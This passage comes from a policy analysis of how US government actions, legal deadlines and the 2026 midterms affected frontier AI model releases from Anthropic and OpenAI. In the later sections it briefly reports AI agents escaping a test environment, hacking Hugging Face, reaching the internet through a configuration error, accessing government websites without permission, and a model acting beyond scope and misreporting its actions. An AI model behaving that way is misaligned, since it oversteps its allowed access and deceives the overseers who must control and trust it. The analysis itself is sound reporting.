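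Other facts make it less likely that leverage was the main motive. The report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, rather than from an official with a grudge. Amazon's contact in the government was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) considered him more reasonable towards Anthropic than the defence secretary. Two weeks later the government also held back a model made by OpenAI, which had its own contract to provide AI for classified military systems.

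As concessions, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. None of the published commitments concerns surveillance or weapons. If the administration was using the order as leverage, it visibly gained more oversight of releases, but not military use of Claude.

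A real security concern, made worse by bad relations between Anthropic and the administration, is probably the best explanation for the directive. The government could end speculation about its motive by publishing the directive and the evidence behind it. Either way, Anthropic was under pressure to settle quickly. Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the company's planned stock-market listing.

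### GPT-5.6 and the planned open launch

On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 partners access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI proposed the names, officials gave feedback on them, and the company expected to add more customers the following week (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The government was again concerned about security, because the model was much better at hacking than OpenAI's earlier ones.

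Sam Altman publicly called the request "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was releasing a preview instead of the open-access launch it had planned. His post, quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, shows when the public launch would have happened without the request, a date that is missing in most cases. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI launched publicly on 9 July. This supports the earlier estimate that the request delayed public access by 13 days.

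OpenAI launched one day after getting permission, which suggests that permission was the last obstacle. But it had said that people would test the model for two more weeks before the public launch, until about 10 July. If OpenAI considered those tests essential, it might have waited anyway. Altman's post makes this unlikely, and OpenAI may have planned the extra tests only because it had the time.

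The estimate could also be too low. OpenAI had shown officials its plans before 26 June, so those talks could already have pushed back its planned release date.

| Model and users | Without the intervention | What happened | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, the public | Available from 9 June | Offline from 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | Available from 9 June, for existing partners | Offline from 12 to 26 June | 14 |
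| Mythos 5, other partners | Available from 9 June | Some still waiting on 30 June | 18 or more |
| GPT-5.6, the public | Launch on 26 June | Launch on 9 July | 13 |

OpenAI objected to this kind of government access process becoming the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and people defending computer systems. The company agreed to the request because it thought this was the best way to launch widely within weeks.

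The two interventions partly offset each other commercially. From 26 to 30 June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could sell its newest model to the public. Fable 5 then returned eight days before GPT-5.6 launched, which made up for a little of the time Anthropic had lost.

### The June order

Companies can also put political pressure on release dates. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before the directive. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical version in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The main change was that companies would give the government up to 30 days of early access instead of 90. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, called this a minor win for the technology industry in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security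 Executive Order* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide whether a model's hacking capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then volunteer to give the government access, and the two choose together which trusted partners get the model early. The order also specifies that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

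Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, although news reports usually described them as running up to the public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. A lab that spent the full 30 days on government review and then held a 13-day partner preview, as long as GPT-5.6's, would release its model publicly after 43 days.

The review doesn't have to delay anything, though. A lab that plans to give partners a model on 1 October could hand it to the government on 1 September, while its own staff are still testing it. The lab would lose time only if the review became the last step left to finish, for example because officials asked for changes.

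### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House announced in early August that it had met the deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework does not restrict open models after their release. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That incentive is weaker for Chinese labs, so the framework may delay American models without delaying their Chinese competitors.

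Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's account of the case. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the government declined to hand over the key documents on 30 October.

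Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) described the government's index of the withheld records, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document from 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information covered by other secrecy laws, and internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its account matches The Information's on the main points.

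Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, because publishing them would help developers prepare for them and could help attackers. The reason for keeping the basic procedure secret is less clear. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggested keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

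The secrecy also makes later delays hard to study. In June both companies announced the government's involvement, but since August a lab could have spent 30 days in review without customers learning about it. Even a model released on its announced date could have been delayed.

### The request about British testers

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed Politico's report of the request, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg.

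An administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, so any earlier American review must have left time for those tests.

Anthropic appears to have agreed. It offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so the institute didn't get it. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible.

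The request doesn't directly delay a public launch, because testing by the British institute is voluntary and labs can launch without it. A lab that wants both reviews now has to hold them one after the other, which could add days or weeks. A lab in a hurry would be more likely to skip or shorten the British tests, so it would launch on the same date with a model that had less outside testing.

### White House influence over CAISSI

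The main American counterpart to the British institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has about 30 staff, and estimates of its annual budget range from $10 million to just under $15 million.

The White House has taken more control of the centre's public work. On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. A few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request, because of a conflict with the planned executive order, CNN reported. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the order gave the centre no role. Officials later told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's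 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader at the time.

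Critics told the Associated Press they feared political appointees would change or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That view has some basis, because the centre had little influence before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that nobody in government or at the labs has to act on the centre's evaluations.

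According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that had failed to satisfy Commerce two weeks earlier. The centre has published no report that would confirm Anthropic's account.

Cairncross's office asked labs to withhold models from British testers and is keeping the framework secret, and Cairncross is due to supervise some of the federal testers. If a model is late, officials in that office could attribute the delay to a test result, and outsiders could not check whether the tests or politics caused it.

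### Is this licensing?

In an ordinary licensing system, a company cannot legally sell something until officials approve it. The American arrangement has some features of such a system.

| Feature of licensing | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A law requires permission to release a model | No |
| Officials approve particular releases | Yes, at least for GPT-5.6 and the return of Fable 5 |
| Companies lose something by going ahead anyway | Not by law, but Anthropic resisted a request and then received an order |
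| Companies can read the criteria | The public can't, and it is unclear which companies can |
| Companies can appeal | No clear route |

The argument for calling it licensing is based on how the government acted. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress article that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The export controls on Anthropic also act as a threat to every other company. On this view, OpenAI's agreement wasn't really voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to a rival that resisted.

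Critics outside Conner's employer, a liberal think tank that opposes Trump, agreed with the description. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order had established a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the regime "informal" and complained that it had no consistent rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing.

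The opposing argument relies on the law. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and another Just Security article argued that the president couldn't have created it without authority from Congress. Courts would block a permit system imposed without that authority. OpenAI also described its decision as cooperation and didn't claim that it had to comply.

That legal protection is limited in practice. Anthropic obeyed the directive, and its model was available again in less than three weeks, probably sooner than a lawsuit could have helped. The 2018 export law also exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review. A company preparing to sell shares has further reasons to avoid suing the government.

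"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated two models in June and July. It is less clear that the term fits every frontier release since, because the framework is secret and outsiders don't know which launches needed approval. Conner (2026) acknowledged in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

A published licensing rule would delay every covered model by a similar amount, and labs could plan for it. An informal system lets officials delay one company while its rival goes ahead, which hurts the delayed company much more than a delay that applies to everyone. Conner suggested that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while excluding the Democrats. There is no evidence that officials did this, but the current rules wouldn't require them to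 disclose it.

### Products that reached Europe late

When a company launches a product in Europe, it is often already selling the same product elsewhere. The earlier launch date gives a rough estimate of when the European launch would have happened without official action, which the American cases don't offer. Companies also have other reasons to launch later in Europe, such as translation.

| Product | Rule involved | Expected or existing access | Access in the EU | Delay |
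|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection | Already available | Offline from 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Google's Bard | Data protection | Planned for mid-June 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act | US launch on 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months |
| Meta AI | Data protection | On hold from 14 June 2024 | 20 March 2025 | 9 months |
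| Llama 3.2 models that read images | "Unpredictable" regulation | 25 September 2024 elsewhere | Licence excluded EU companies | Indefinite |

The ChatGPT case in Italy and the Bard case are the clearest because a regulator's action is on record in both. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT there after adding privacy notices and age checks. Google told Ireland's data protection regulator that it would launch Bard that week, but the regulator hadn't yet received the information it wanted. Google launched Bard a month later, with changes.

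Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to let competitors' products work with theirs. It claimed complying could harm users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, saw the decision as an admission that Apple's AI features would hold back competition.

Both sides were arguing in their own interest, but Apple's release on the Mac suggests that the law did affect the date. The Act's rules covered the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac, and Apple let Europeans use the same features on Macs in American English from October 2024. The law may not account for all five months, because the features reached iPhones in the EU at the same time as support for French, German, Italian and Spanish.

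Meta had planned to train its AI on public posts by European adults. Ireland's regulator asked it to wait, and Meta said that without those posts it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. The regulator had objected only to the training data, so Meta could have launched an assistant trained on other data, and the nine-month delay was partly its own choice. Meta eventually launched a text-only version that hadn't been trained on Europeans' data.

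Meta's decision to withhold its image-reading Llama models had the weakest connection to a specific rule, because Meta cited uncertainty about European regulation in general. Withholding a model also pressures lawmakers, and Meta was campaigning for looser rules at the time.

None of the companies in the table blamed the EU's AI Act for a completed delay. Commentators sometimes suspect the Act without good evidence. For example, OpenAI's Sora reached the EU in February 2025, but it reached the UK, where the Act doesn't apply, at the same time.

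In 2026 some Europeans had to wait for frontier models because of American rules rather than European ones. The June directive cut off Fable 5 for everyone, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Axios noted that the White House was restricting Europe's access to frontier models even as European governments joined its effort to secure AI supply chains.

### Do legal deadlines make releases bunch?

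Companies might hurry to release models before a new rule takes effect. Economists call this kind of clustering "bunching". It makes sense only if companies gain something by launching early, which depends on the details of each law.

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect on 2 February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had to meet its requirements since 2 August 2025, including technical documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessments. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those requirements, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

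That last provision gave labs a clear reason to hurry in 2025. A model launched on 1 August got two more years to comply than one launched two days later. If labs valued the extra time, they should have launched more models in July and fewer in August.

Two of the leading labs instead released models less than a week after the deadline. OpenAI released its open-weight models on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. OpenAI had planned to release the open-weight models in mid-July but delayed them until after the deadline. xAI launched Grok 4 before the deadline, in July, but Musk had announced that timing in June and didn't mention the Act.

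The extra time may not have mattered much, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to follow the EU's code of practice and nobody could be fined for another year. These launches are good evidence that the deadline wasn't the main influence on the labs' schedules, although a lab could have changed the release date of a less prominent model. Labs had even less reason to hurry releases out before enforcement began in August 2026, because enforcement applied to models already on sale as well as new ones.

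The launches before California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect look like a better example of bunching. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on new models when they release them. The cluster of launches in November and December 2025, and the seven-week gap after it, would fit a rush to release models before that date.

But releases followed much the same pattern the previous winter, without any such law. Four of the American labs launched flagship models in December 2024, and the next flagship didn't arrive until February 2025, although OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, on 31 January. The holidays and competition between labs can explain the timing in both winters. Most of these labs were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards, so launching before January saved them little work.

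New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. These duties mostly apply to the company and continue after a launch, so a lab that releases a model on 31 December will still have to report its incidents from the next day.

Many launches in December 2026 would be weak evidence that labs were releasing models early to avoid the new rules in January, since labs launched several models in each of the previous two Decembers. The evidence would be stronger if a lab released a model in the last days of the year with safety documents that would have broken those rules.

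## A dated sequence: delays and launches around the 2026 midterms

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched three flagship models, held back at least two others and paused some of their training. Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November, in the middle of these events. The order of events makes some explanations for the delays much harder to believe.

### AI in the campaign

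Very few voters considered AI the most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the issue that would decide their vote, compared with 22% who chose the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the most important problem facing the country.

Despite those figures, campaigns took the subject seriously. The Democrats' congressional campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in the messages it suggested to allied groups in almost half of the key battleground races. Democrats spent more on advertisements about technology and AI than on those about crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. On the Republican side, a Trump-backed group attacked Democrats for their links to data centres.

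The Democrats won the midterms. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that 40 of the 41 places that voted on data centres opposed unchecked development, and that technology shares fell because investors expected slower construction. But people who object to a data centre may not mind when a chatbot comes out. After the result, the labs had good reason to expect new laws, but delaying a launch by a few weeks seemed unlikely to make them more popular with voters.

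### Brockman's retreat from a super PAC

The AI industry's campaign money became an embarrassment. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), spent tens of millions of dollars, partly to oppose candidates who wanted stricter AI rules or limits on data centres. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised the group $50 million.

Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI president Brockman had given the super PAC $25 million and would not give the rest. About 100 Democratic campaign staff had urged party leaders to reject the super PAC's money. Some OpenAI employees had donated more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC.

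The Times published its report on 30 September, two days after OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. But Brockman had told staff in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to donate more. He had made up his mind at least three months before the report, so the closeness of the two dates is not evidence that OpenAI was making concessions to voters all at once.

Backlash clearly affected how Brockman spent his money, but there is no sign that it affected what OpenAI launched. OpenAI also kept its political aims, backing a new group that will try to prevent bans on data centres from 2027 onwards.

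### Election safeguards without delays

As in 2024, the labs prepared for the election mainly by trying to block misuse. In June, Bernard (2026) compared their plans in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. OpenAI banned mass-produced campaign messages, refused political advertisements and marked its images as AI-made. Anthropic added banners that sent voters to a non-profit's voting information, and tested whether its models would run influence campaigns by themselves. Google watermarked its models' output. xAI had no clear election policy.

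None of the plans Bernard described involved postponing a model. OpenAI even offered makers of voting systems advanced access to its models with the strongest hacking skills, presumably so they could find weaknesses before attackers did. Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that the labs had also set up war rooms by election day.

The safeguards had gaps. Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT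 to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 false stories in news outlets around the world.

All of this involved models that were already on sale, so delaying the next flagship would not have prevented it. Anthropic's models don't generate images, video or audio, so fear of deepfakes can't explain a delay to Claude.

### From GPT-6 Astra to Anthropic's delay

The trouble that preceded the autumn's delays began before the last months of the campaign. In July OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, 11 weeks before the vote, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

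| Date in 2026 | Days from the vote | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 61 before | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, to businesses first |
| 12–13 September | 52–51 before | Four labs support a possible pause in development |
| About 20 September | 44 before | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | 36 before | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | 35 before | AI executives meet Trump; OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol |
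| 1 October | 33 before | OpenAI resumes training |
| 3 November | Election day | Democrats win control of Congress |
| 9 November | 6 after | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | 14 after | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 30 November | 27 after | Anthropic announces its delays |

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. A week later, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with other labs, but that competitors might refuse.

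*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, then all endorsed a possible pause in a single weekend. Dario Amodei had published an essay proposing new AI rules that Saturday. The endorsements didn't commit any company to a date, and OpenAI launched another model about two weeks later.

OpenAI did pause some training voluntarily. One of its research models had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, Reuters reported.

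Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 alongside Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of the same model for approved organisations. Three weeks later, the company said it had paused general releases of new frontier models.

### The faults the labs described

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model's persistence could lead to unauthorised actions. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) noted that the company had recently disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission.

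In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, scientists discussed two faults in the model: failing to stay "within scope" (doing things the user hadn't authorised) and failing to report accurately what it had done. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that OpenAI hadn't published enough for outsiders to judge how likely this model was to cause harm.

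Anthropic, by contrast, said its misuse classifiers were below the standard it wanted for more capable models. Johnson reported that the company also worried about the model taking unauthorised actions, and that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

OpenAI's explanation is easier to believe than Anthropic's because OpenAI's agents had been publicly causing this kind of trouble since July, while outsiders can't check Anthropic's classifiers. A stronger model does need better protection, since whatever gets through can do more damage. That could explain why the classifiers were good enough for Fable 5.2 on 9 November but not for a newer model three weeks later.

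### Was OpenAI waiting for the vote?

The dates look suspicious at first. OpenAI held back its best new model five weeks before the midterms and launched a successor two weeks after the vote. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 only six days after the vote.

But chance could plausibly explain this timing. If flagship launches come at random at the earlier rate of three every 60 days, two or more would fall in any given two weeks about 16% of the time. In 2025, when there was no federal election, the labs launched three flagships in the equivalent two weeks of November. One election is too little data to show statistically whether the vote affected launch timing, so what OpenAI did before the vote matters more.

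The launch of GPT-6 Astra is the strongest evidence against the idea that labs held back models because of the election. OpenAI had already delayed the model in August because of its hacking abilities, and few people would have doubted a safety explanation for waiting another two months. Bernard listed cyberattacks on campaigns and voting systems among the fears about AI in this election, yet OpenAI launched the model it considered its most dangerous at hacking 61 days before the vote. OpenAI may have thought that was early enough to avoid the campaign's most sensitive weeks, but it kept the model on sale throughout them.

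The next launch is also hard to explain if OpenAI was avoiding the election. On 29 September, the day after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, noted that OpenAI had only just released the previous Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the new version nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

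Bernard also mentioned the worry that autonomous agents could make deceptive campaigns very cheap to run. A lab worried about this should have been more concerned about an 80% price cut five weeks before the vote than about a somewhat better flagship model.

OpenAI also restarted its most advanced training a month before the election. Anthropic announced its delays after the election, when a lab waiting for the vote would have had no reason to hold anything back.

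GPT-6.2 Astra provides weaker evidence. A lab that was only waiting for the vote would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra afterwards with few changes. OpenAI apparently skipped that model and launched a newer one. The newer model had stricter protections against hacking, which OpenAI warned might get in the way of some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). This fits the safety explanation better. However, those protections mostly stop customers from misusing the model, so they don't prove that OpenAI had fixed the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was that it might misbehave by itself.

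No lab, employee, leaked document or news report seems to have directly linked any of these dates to the election. The closest is a comment by Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). Rolfes thought the two companies' calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before their stock-market listings and the midterms, "when the political winds could shift". He was discussing executives' public statements, not the release date of any model.

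In 2024, by contrast, Mira Murati openly said that election misinformation would affect the release of Sora. Labs may have become more guarded since then, and insiders sometimes talk only years later, so the lack of a reported link after one month is at most moderate evidence that there isn't one.

### The White House meeting

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives, including Brockman, were due to meet President Trump. It might have wanted a recent example of restraint to show at the meeting.

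That would have been a strange way to please President Trump. He had called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal was also the first to report the delay, so OpenAI may not have chosen when the news came out, although companies sometimes leak their own announcements.

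The developer conference on 29 September is a simpler explanation. It was the obvious place to present a new flagship, so OpenAI had to decide by then whether GPT-6.1 Astra was ready. Holding back its best model just before the event was awkward, which makes it more likely that OpenAI had found a real problem.

### Regulatory capture

Some of the harshest critics of the proposed pause thought the labs wanted to protect their lead. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its existing firms. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Rolfes thought the largest companies were building a "moat" and using safety as the reason.

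In response, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to its training pause. Yildirim reported that OpenAI was also supporting two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI labs.

This kind of audit could help the leading companies, depending on who conducts it. Olson reported that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's delay but wanted independent evaluators, "without these companies just capturing regulation for their benefit".

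Regulatory capture is a plausible motive for the joint endorsement of a pause and for the proposed laws. It is a poor explanation for the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra, because a pause preserves a lab's lead only if its rivals stop too, and a lab that delays alone gives them time to catch up.

Anthropic's delay is less clear-cut. Amodei hoped it would encourage other companies to call for a larger halt, and suggested Congress could let the government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, decide when a pause is needed. If every competitor then had to stop, Anthropic would regain much of what it had given up. A pause might also lead to restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which some American companies use because they are cheaper.

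The investor Gavin Baker took a middle view. He thought Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. A rule written with good intentions can still keep out smaller companies. The dispute over regulatory capture is therefore mostly about whether the proposed laws are wise, and it does little to explain why a particular model was late.

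### Good publicity

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suspected the companies of changing the subject. She said Silicon Valley is more comfortable talking about threats to humanity's existence than about surveillance, the use of AI in war or the environmental harm from data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI were also under pressure from people in their own field. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic with a widely read post calling for a pause. The companies treated the post as a chance to advertise their safety work.

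OpenAI got some publicity from its training pause, since its spokesperson cited the pause when reporters asked about the company's motives. The company seems to have taken three weeks to tell the public that training had restarted, so many people probably assumed in the meantime that it was still paused. An 11-day pause sets a large lab back fairly little, and the publicity may have been worth more to OpenAI than the lost time.

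The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as an attempt to look responsible, because OpenAI could have done that with less damage to itself. Astra's successor arrived seven weeks after the delay, and in the meantime OpenAI had to admit that its newest flagship was unsafe.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic had more money at stake than any of its competitors that autumn. In September Olson expected it to seek $100 billion from investors at a $2 trillion valuation. When it filed for the listing in late October, it reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and a net loss of $80.7 billion.

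A company preparing to go public has to convince investors that it is growing quickly and that it won't cause a disaster, so a listing could be a reason to launch a model or to hold one back. Fable 5.2 came out less than three weeks after the filing and gave Anthropic something new to sell. The timing is at least as consistent with the listing as with the election.

The delay on 30 November fits this explanation less well. Anthropic's shares were already trading, so the announcement came too late to attract buyers to the sale, though it could still affect the share price. It was also unclear beforehand whether investors would welcome restraint, since global markets had fallen on the Monday after the four labs endorsed a possible pause in September.

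### Too few chips

OpenAI was short of computing capacity in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing subscribers using Astra. Siddiqui described the freeze and the talk of slowing development as a "double-pause". OpenAI had less to gain from launching another model while it couldn't serve all the customers who wanted its current flagship.

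Later launches are consistent with a shortage that was easing.

| Model | Launch | Who got it first | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Businesses | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | Users of ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and developers | $8 | $40 |

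According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks. If that made the new flagship cheaper to run, OpenAI could offer it to ordinary subscribers on the first day, which it hadn't done with GPT-6 Astra.

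But OpenAI could have managed a shortage with higher prices or usage limits, without calling GPT-6.1 Astra unsafe. Admitting that a model might exceed its authority was damaging for a company that sells agents to businesses. As with Mythos Preview, scarce chips probably made the delay less costly without being the main reason for it.

### A warning two days after the vote

A METR report that had nothing to do with the election may explain more about Anthropic's delay than the vote does. METR published it on 5 November, after several months of work with Anthropic. METR estimated that AI models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in AI research. The report alarmed many safety researchers, who were also angry that Anthropic had redacted so much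 of the evidence.

Some of the measures Anthropic announced on 30 November directly address this problem. The company said it would try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones, and that it had given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to what its own employees have. Neither measure would do much to calm voters angry about data centres.

Researchers had also been demanding that Anthropic slow down on its own. In late October Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that Amodei had proposed slowing down but seemed unwilling to do it alone. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, called for Anthropic or OpenAI to stop first, even though a one-sided pause couldn't last long. A month later Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own.

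These researchers are a tiny part of the public, but some of them have friends and former colleagues at the labs, and Anthropic needs to recruit people who share their worries. If backlash affected Anthropic's schedule, it more likely came from them than from voters. Amodei hasn't said so, and the company may have reached the same conclusions from its own data, which METR had used.

### Fear of the new Congress

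The midterm result will affect the labs for two years. Before the election, Representative Greg Casar said that Democrats would call AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House. Irwin and colleagues expected aggressive investigations of how the companies had responded to the hacking incidents, and thought that laws making developers liable for harm were now possible. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that by early October the industry's leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress.

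This explanation has some advantages over election caution. It doesn't depend on labs relaxing after 3 November, so it is compatible with Anthropic's delay. It also fits the faults that worried the labs. An executive who expects questions about agents breaking into government websites has a good reason not to release an even more persistent model. Neither company mentioned deepfakes, the usual fear before an election, among its reasons.

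Fear of Congress is a weaker explanation for the launches. Anthropic and OpenAI both released flagships within two weeks of the Democrats' victory, when that fear should have been greatest. They could have been hurrying to launch before the new members took their seats in January, but if the same fear can explain both launching and waiting, it would fit almost any sequence of dates.

The threat of new laws was also less immediate than one might expect from the result. Democrats disagreed about what to do, and one party insider told Irwin there was "no plan". Any law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hearings could come much sooner, so the labs probably had more reason to fear embarrassment than regulation in the short run.

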